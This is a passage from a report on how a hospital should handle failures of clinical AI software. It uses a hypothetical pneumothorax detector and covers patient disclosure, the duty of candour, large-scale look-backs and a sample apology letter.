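A flag is a better default than an explanation, though the evidence isn't strong. In the randomised trial with a deliberately biased model, explanations didn't clearly protect clinicians from being misled. Pozzi and colleagues warn that explanations can backfire by giving clinicians a false sense of justification, and mention indicators of a system's reliability as an alternative. Stanford's five monitoring models identified doubtful results, but the study didn't test whether their flags improve radiologists' decisions.

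The hospital should therefore test a flag on its own cases before showing it to anyone. A radiologist can use a message like "In our audit, 3 in 10 results like this were wrong", but "Confidence: 72%" is useful only if the hospital has checked that the scores are well calibrated. The screen also shouldn't show a green tick when there is no flag, because Stanford's models sometimes all agreed with a wrong result.

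A flag works best if it also changes who looks at the scan. *MultiRetNet* describes a model for reading eye scans and proposes sending low-confidence cases to a more senior reviewer before anyone makes a referral. The reviewer should record a reading before seeing the AI's answer or any heat map.

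## What to tell patients

A hospital may need to tell patients before an examination that it uses AI, and afterwards if the software failed. Telling them beforehand helps them decide whether to accept the service. After a failure, patients may need the information to get treatment, complain or make a claim, so a leaflet about the hospital's use of AI doesn't replace telling a patient that nobody noticed their collapsed lung.

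### Telling patients that the hospital uses AI

Most US adults say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites surveys in which 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI. *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* (Malcom) reports that 57.7% had little trust in their health system to make sure an AI tool wouldn't harm them. *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the share of people open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

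Mello, Char and Xu start from the legal doctrine of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose information that is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service. Doctors don't usually mention automatic ECG readers or simple risk calculators, although these also affect treatment. The surveys suggest that many patients would see AI differently from these tools. The framework covers only tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI is rare in healthcare (Stanford Health Policy, 2025).

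Under a materiality standard, whether to tell patients about an AI tool depends on the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review, recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, when they interact directly with a chatbot, or when the hospital will use their data for purposes beyond ordinary care. By this standard, patients should be told about the pneumothorax reader but not about software that books the X-ray rooms.

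Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that a doctor should disclose a risk if it is serious enough, given how bad and how likely the harm is, from the viewpoint of both a reasonable patient and the particular patient. For example, a slightly paralysed hand matters more to a concert pianist than to most people. A grave enough harm may need disclosure even if its probability is well below 1%.

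Kiener applies the duty to disclose to cyberattacks, bias and what he calls a "mismatch". One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients normally received aggressive treatment, so the rating would be dangerous for one who didn't. Kiener argues that a machine's bias should be disclosed even though doctors don't have to disclose their own, because patients already know doctors are fallible but tend to assume that machines aren't. He adds that a patient who consents takes on a risk the doctor would otherwise have had to answer for.

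*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) rejects a general duty to disclose the use of AI that supports decisions. Hatherley argues that hospitals should restrict or stop using unreliable or biased tools. Asking patients to accept the risk instead shifts responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without disclosing it. Patients' preferences aren't enough to create a duty to disclose, because gay doctors in a homophobic society would then have to reveal their sexuality. Hatherley worries most that a hospital that has disclosed its use of AI may claim to have done its duty when the AI causes harm.

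Hatherley is right that no consent form makes an unsafe tool acceptable. But he also argues that hospitals can control the risks in other ways, and little evidence supports one of his examples, heat maps meant to help clinicians spot bad outputs. Telling patients about the AI can also help an auditor. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that patients who know AI contributed to their scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody would otherwise notice. A sentence in the appointment letter is enough to tell them, and it needn't come with a right to refuse the software.

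In some places, the law already requires disclosure to patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. Italy requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. Under the EU rule, a hospital in France would have to disclose its chatbot but not its pneumothorax reader, while one in Italy would have to disclose both.

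### What changes once the hospital knows about a fault

Suppose an audit finds that the pneumothorax software's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%. This table extends each position to that situation.

| Position | On using AI | Once the hospital knows about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mello, Char and Xu | Tell patients if it is material to their decision | A measured fault is more clearly material than the mere use of AI, but consent comes too late for patients already scanned |
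| Kiener | Tell patients if the harm is bad enough and likely enough | The hospital can now estimate the likelihood, and a wider duty to warn covers past patients |
| Hatherley | No general duty | Restrict or withdraw the tool; silence would protect the people he wants to hold accountable |

For future patients, Hatherley's answer is the best. A hospital that knows its software misses three cases in ten should change how it uses the software, instead of asking each patient to accept the risk.

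It is too late for past patients to decide about the scan, but they may still need to decide whether to seek care. Kiener's duty to warn is therefore a stronger reason to tell them than informed consent is. Some US courts have held that doctors need to disclose only risks "inherent" in a procedure, and a fault that the supplier can repair arguably isn't inherent. Those rulings may limit what belongs on a consent form, but they don't justify withholding a missed diagnosis from a patient.

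Hatherley's objections don't apply to disclosing failures. Admitting an error after it happens can't excuse it in advance, and patients need to know about a failure to hold anyone accountable for it.

### The duty of candour

In England, a hospital that finds a missed diagnosis also has legal obligations. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* (Quick, 2022) describes two duties to be open with patients when care goes wrong.

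| | Professional duty | Statutory duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Individual clinicians | NHS trusts and other organisations that the Care Quality Commission regulates |
| What triggers it | Any harm, including low harm; near misses are left to judgement | Death, or severe, moderate or prolonged psychological harm |
| What it requires | An explanation and an apology | Prompt notice, support, a truthful account, an apology and a written follow-up |
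| Who enforces it | Professional regulators | The Commission, through warnings, conditions, fines and prosecution |

"Moderate" harm includes an unplanned readmission or extra time in hospital. The duty applies even if nobody made a mistake. It also applies when new information emerges, however old the incident, so it covers a fault that an audit finds two years later.

NHS trusts must also disclose incidents that could still lead to such harm, whereas private clinics and GP practices don't have to until the harm has occurred. If an audit finds an unreported pneumothorax in a patient who feels well, an NHS trust may therefore have a statutory duty to tell the patient when a private clinic would not. The clinic's doctors would still have a professional duty to tell the patient.

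Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of liability, though managers sometimes worry that apologising concedes a claim. Quick also cites US programmes that combined openness with early offers of compensation and whose liability costs didn't rise.

NHS trusts do not always comply with requirements to tell patients and families about harm. In the first year of a scheme for severe birth injuries, all trusts had told the NHS's claims body within 30 days, but only 77% had told the families. Fines have been small. Royal Cornwall Hospitals, for example, paid £16,250 for 13 breaches. Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 documents in *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England* and concluded that an organisation's culture can influence its response to harm more than the law does.

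#### What patients want to hear

*The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals on the disclosure* (Sattar, Johnson and Lawton, 2020) combined 15 interview and focus-group studies with 1,205 participants. Patients wanted information, sincere regret and a promise of improvement. Clinicians mostly supported disclosure in principle, but they feared blame and lawsuits and didn't know what to say. Some admitted to wording an account so that the patient wouldn't recognise the error.

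The conversation needn't take long. In *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, 49 teams of doctors and nurses told an actress about a serious mistake. They took just under ten minutes on average and apologised two or three times.

AI adds questions that clinicians may not be able to answer, such as who is responsible for the software. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness Among Romanian Healthcare*, tested 109 healthcare staff on the rules that apply after an AI error and found an average score of 11.6 out of 20. Staff who scored higher were more confident about disclosing such errors (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs). A hospital can at least make sure someone who knows the answers is available for the conversation, although the correlation doesn't prove that training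 staff would help.

### When many patients may be affected

A candour conversation starts with a known patient. A software fault often starts with a list of several thousand people, most of whom are fine. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs about 150 hospitals, has had a detailed policy for such events. The Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2012) describes three kinds of disclosure:

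- In clinical disclosure, the patient's own clinician explains a harmful event as part of ordinary care.
- In institutional disclosure, the hospital's leaders join the clinician to explain an event that caused, or will probably cause, death or serious injury. They also tell the patient about their rights.
- In large-scale disclosure, officials coordinate notices to many patients after a system failure, usually with a public announcement.

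One fault can require all three. The large-scale process begins when staff discover that a harmful event was part of a system problem affecting several patients. Faulty AI will often meet that condition, because the same version reads everyone's scans.

The policy requires disclosure if an event had a noticeable effect on the patient, changed their care, or carries a clinically significant risk of serious harm later, even if the chance is small. A harm that is merely "plausible" or "hypothetical" doesn't count. When nobody can determine how likely or how severe the harm is, a panel of experts gathers the facts, and a multidisciplinary board decides whether disclosure is ethically warranted. If the risk later turns out to be negligible, the hospital must tell the patients that too.

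Fierce Healthcare's *Don't cover up large-scale adverse events* reports that the board used a matrix of probability and severity, which favoured disclosure if at least one patient in 10,000 could expect health effects that needed treatment or would become serious without it. The article also raises the concern that this threshold might be given too much weight. Firm evidence of harm often emerges only after a look-back has begun, so a hospital may have to disclose before it knows how likely harm is.

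The policy also bars staff from giving patients information that comes from the VHA's quality-assurance documents, because US law protects those documents. This rule could cause problems for an auditor. A hospital with a similar rule could ask a radiologist to re-read the X-ray and issue a corrected report. That report would be part of the patient's clinical record, so staff could base their conversation with the patient on it.

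A revised directive followed in October 2018. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Disclosure Policy Requirements Should Be Clarified* still found unclear wording and inconsistent practice during inspections in 2022 and 2023.

#### What happened when hospitals used the policy

*Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* (Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues, 2016) reports on 97 interviews about events at nine VHA sites. Each event affected between 168 and 6,805 patients. None involved AI. Most exposed patients to a small risk of infection, for example because staff had cleaned endoscopes badly or reused insulin pens.

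Most sites sent certified letters, which most of the patients disliked. They would have preferred a phone call followed by an ordinary letter. One said the call "kept me from being shocked". Patients also wanted more detail about what had happened so they could judge their own risk, and preferred to hear it from someone with good communication skills, such as a nurse or social worker.

Delays caused the most harm. One hospital director described waiting weeks for approval of the letters, which made the hospital look as if it was hiding something. Many patients first learned of the problem from the news. Some sites had to send several rounds of notices because their first search had missed patients. Waiting about two weeks for test results made people more anxious.

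Disclosure made some patients lose trust in their hospital, but others trusted theirs more because it had told them. Maguire and colleagues interviewed patients at only four of the nine sites, partly because some directors thought interviews would be disruptive, so the worst experiences may be missing.

#### Two software errors that were not AI

It can be hard to identify the right patients to tell. In May 2018, the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had missed a final breast-screening invitation. He blamed a computer algorithm and said that between 135 and 270 of the women might have had their lives shortened. An independent review later that year found that the number was much lower and that much of the trouble came from confusion about the age at which invitations should stop. Many women had been frightened about missing an invitation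 they were never due. Before a hospital announces a number, it should write down exactly who counts as affected and test the definition on a few records.

In 2016, the UK regulator warned of an error in one GP record system's version of QRISK2, a formula that estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Some patients may have wrongly received statins or gone without them. The regulator considered the risk to patients low and left GPs to contact those who needed further action. Contacting only those patients is sensible when the software can recalculate everyone's result, because the new results show whose care might change.

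### Who is owed what in the pneumothorax example

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software has had a sensitivity of 70%, instead of 90%, for a whole audit cycle. It has found 140 of the 200 pneumothoraces instead of 180, missing 40 it would normally have caught. The number of patients who went undiagnosed depends on how many of the missed cases the radiologists caught.

| Hypothetical audit cycle | Radiologists catch 95% | Radiologists catch 85% |
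|---|---|---|
| Extra misses by the software | 40 | 40 |
| Reported by a radiologist anyway | 38 | 34 |
| Missed by everyone because of the fault | 2 | 6 |
| Missed by everyone even in a normal cycle | 10 | 10 |

The 95% figure fits the hospital's earlier shadow-mode audit, in which radiologists reported 170 of the 180 pneumothoraces that the software found (94%). The rate might have fallen to 85% if radiologists have since come to rely on the software, and the same fault would then leave three times as many patients undiagnosed.

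#### Finding the missed patients

About 9,320 X-rays have no flag from the software and no pneumothorax in the report. Re-reading them all at a minute each would take a radiologist about 155 hours.

It is quicker to run a repaired version of the software on the stored images first. If its false alarm rate is normal, it will newly flag fewer than 500 X-rays on which nobody reported a pneumothorax, and these will take about eight hours to read. They should include the X-rays of the two or six patients who went undiagnosed because of the fault. They won't include those of the ten patients whom even working software misses, but the fault is no special reason to search for them.

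The hospital can test this shortcut on the 38 patients whom the faulty version missed but radiologists caught. The repaired version should flag nearly all of them. If it flags only 30, it will probably miss about a fifth of the undiagnosed patients too, and the hospital should re-read the remaining X-rays by hand. Either way, radiologists should start with the newest X-rays, since those patients have the most to gain.

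#### The patients everyone missed

The hospital owes these two or six patients a phone call the same day, a medical assessment, an apology and a written account. It owes them this even if the lung has healed, because a past pneumothorax can affect whether it is safe to fly or scuba dive. If the look-back also uncovers ordinary misses, the hospital owes those patients the same, though it shouldn't blame the fault for those misses.

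Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* summarises a view that a physician who was not directly involved should lead a large-scale disclosure. For a few patients, a doctor they already know may be the better choice.

#### The near misses

The hospital should first check whether the 38 were near misses, since radiologists read unflagged X-rays later than flagged ones. Anyone whose delay changed their treatment or made them worse should be counted among the harmed patients.

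For the rest, the statutory duty doesn't apply, and the professional guidance leaves the decision to the clinician. One doctor in the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed said of such errors that "it's not their problem, it's my problem". That view is reasonable here because these patients got the right diagnosis on time and can't do anything with the news, though in other cases it can be an excuse for secrecy. The hospital should record the software's miss in these patients' notes, include their cases in its public account and answer honestly if they ask.

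#### Everyone else

If we assume that half of missed pneumothoraces need treatment, the VHA board's threshold of one in 10,000 makes it surprisingly clear whether the hospital should write to the other 9,000 or so people.

| Risk to a patient with an unflagged, apparently clear X-ray | Radiologists catch 95% | Radiologists catch 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumothorax because of the fault | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 1,600 |
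| Missed pneumothorax that needs treatment | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 3,100 |
| The same, after a look-back that finds nine in ten | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

Both risks are above the threshold before the look-back and well below it afterwards. If the hospital can finish the look-back within a few days, it should do that first, write only to the patients it finds, and publish a general notice with a phone number. If the supplier needs six weeks to repair the software and no one is free to re-read the X-rays, the hospital should tell everyone now.

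These figures count only the risk the fault added. Ten patients go undiagnosed in a normal cycle, about one in 930 of those with apparently clear X-rays. A hospital that applied the threshold to the total risk would have to write to every patient after every cycle.

### A correct result reached through a shortcut

Suppose a patient with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain in place. The software flagged the X-ray correctly, but the auditor later proves that it was responding to the drain. The auditor still counts the result as anomalous, even though the treatment was right and nothing went wrong for the patient.

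There are good reasons to tell them. The result was right for a reason that had nothing to do with their lungs, and the same software might get their next result wrong. This resembles Kiener's "mismatch", in which a model works only while its hidden assumptions hold. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients want to be able to challenge AI judgments that rest on flawed data or assumptions. A hospital also invites suspicion if it treats a result as an error in its own files but doesn't tell the patient.

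On the other hand, this patient can't act on the information, and no decision would have been different. Doctors sometimes reach the right diagnosis for poor reasons too, and nobody writes to their patients about it. The harm would probably count as hypothetical under the VHA policy. The letter would also be hard to write without frightening someone whose care was fine.

The case against individual notice is stronger, provided the result was correct. But if the software's output is the only evidence for a diagnosis, the hospital doesn't know whether the diagnosis is correct and should check it. If the check involves another test or leads to a change in treatment, the hospital should tell the patient why.

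The hospital has a much more pressing duty to patients without a drain, because the shortcut makes the software more likely to miss their pneumothoraces. It should review their unflagged X-rays and disclose any pneumothorax it finds. It should also describe the shortcut in its public notice.

### Whom patients blame

Hospitals have a motive to leave AI out when they explain an adverse event to patients. In two studies led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim and described by Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action if the event involved AI than if it involved only a human physician. The reaction was milder if the physician had actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

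Other research finds that the public mainly blames the clinician. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. These results are compatible with the Cambridge studies, which measured how much the hospital's share of responsibility grows, while the survey asked who is responsible when AI is involved. Both concern imagined events, and people may react differently to their own missed diagnosis.

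In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital and interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians, alone or in groups. In the survey, 45.1% of patients were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% were unwilling. Those interviewed consistently held physicians responsible ("There has to be a physician behind it," one said) and found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by doctors.

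A hospital can't honestly leave the AI out of its explanation to the patient, because a truthful account has to include why the diagnosis was missed. It also shouldn't exaggerate the doctor's role in the hope of a gentler reaction. If the log shows that the radiologist accepted the software's result in four seconds, the hospital shouldn't call that a careful joint review. Nor should it write that "the AI missed your condition", because that leaves out the people at the hospital who chose the software and signed the report.

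### Public records and the right to an explanation

A public record of AI failures would help people whom the hospital doesn't contact individually. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that hospitals should make their use of AI visible, and that patients should have an accessible way to challenge an important output and get human reconsideration, an explanation or a remedy.

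The hypothetical hospital could publish a short entry on its website with the software's name and version, the dates, the number of X-rays, the drop in sensitivity, the number of patients harmed and what the hospital has changed. It should leave out details such as age and exact date of treatment, since two missed patients are easy to identify. A hospital that publishes may look worse than a neighbour that doesn't, so it would be better if a regulator required all hospitals to publish in the same form.

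EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, but the right is narrower than its name suggests. Under the data protection rules, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of AI's role in decisions for certain listed uses, including emergency triage and eligibility for healthcare. This right doesn't cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a radiologist checks the results of software that detects pneumothorax, usually neither right applies.

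A hospital should still tell patients what the software reported, what the clinician did in response and how often the software is wrong. It shouldn't present a heat map or a chatbot's written reasoning as showing why the software produced its output, because neither is reliable evidence of that. Patients may not insist on more explanation than this. Liu and Liu cite two UK citizens' juries, each of 18 people over five days, that favoured accuracy over explainability in healthcare.

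### What the conversation and the letter should contain

The hospital should tell the patient by phone or in person first, then confirm it in a letter. Whoever speaks to the patient should start with what the X-ray showed, whether the patient has symptoms now and where to go. They should explain how the hospital missed the finding afterwards, because someone who has just heard that they may have a collapsed lung won't take in details about software versions.

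The hypothetical hospital might send this letter the next day.

> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> Dr Osei phoned you yesterday about the chest X-ray you had here on 12 November. It showed a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. We did not report it, and we should have. I am sorry.
>
> A radiologist read your X-ray and did not see the pneumothorax. We also use software called ChestFlag to help us find this condition. It normally finds about nine cases in ten, but between June and November it found about seven in ten. It did not flag your X-ray. We discovered the mistake on 3 December, when we checked older X-rays again.
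>
> Please come for another X-ray tomorrow at 10:00. Do not fly or scuba dive until a doctor tells you it is safe. If you have chest pain or become breathless, call 999.
>
> We do not yet know why the software got worse. Radiologists no longer use it to decide which X-rays to read first. I will write again by 8 January with what we have learned, even if we have not finished.
>
> You can have copies of your X-ray, both reports and the software's result. You can also make a complaint or get independent advice, and I enclose details of how to do both. My direct number is below.
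>
> Dr Ruth Penn, Medical Director

In the letter, a named person who can answer for the hospital apologizes for the missed diagnosis, not for any "distress" or "inconvenience". The letter gives the software's error rate because the VHA's patients wanted enough detail to judge their own risk. It does not claim that working software would have prevented the mistake, although the hospital may be able to establish that by running the repaired version on this X-ray. If so, the January letter should include the result.
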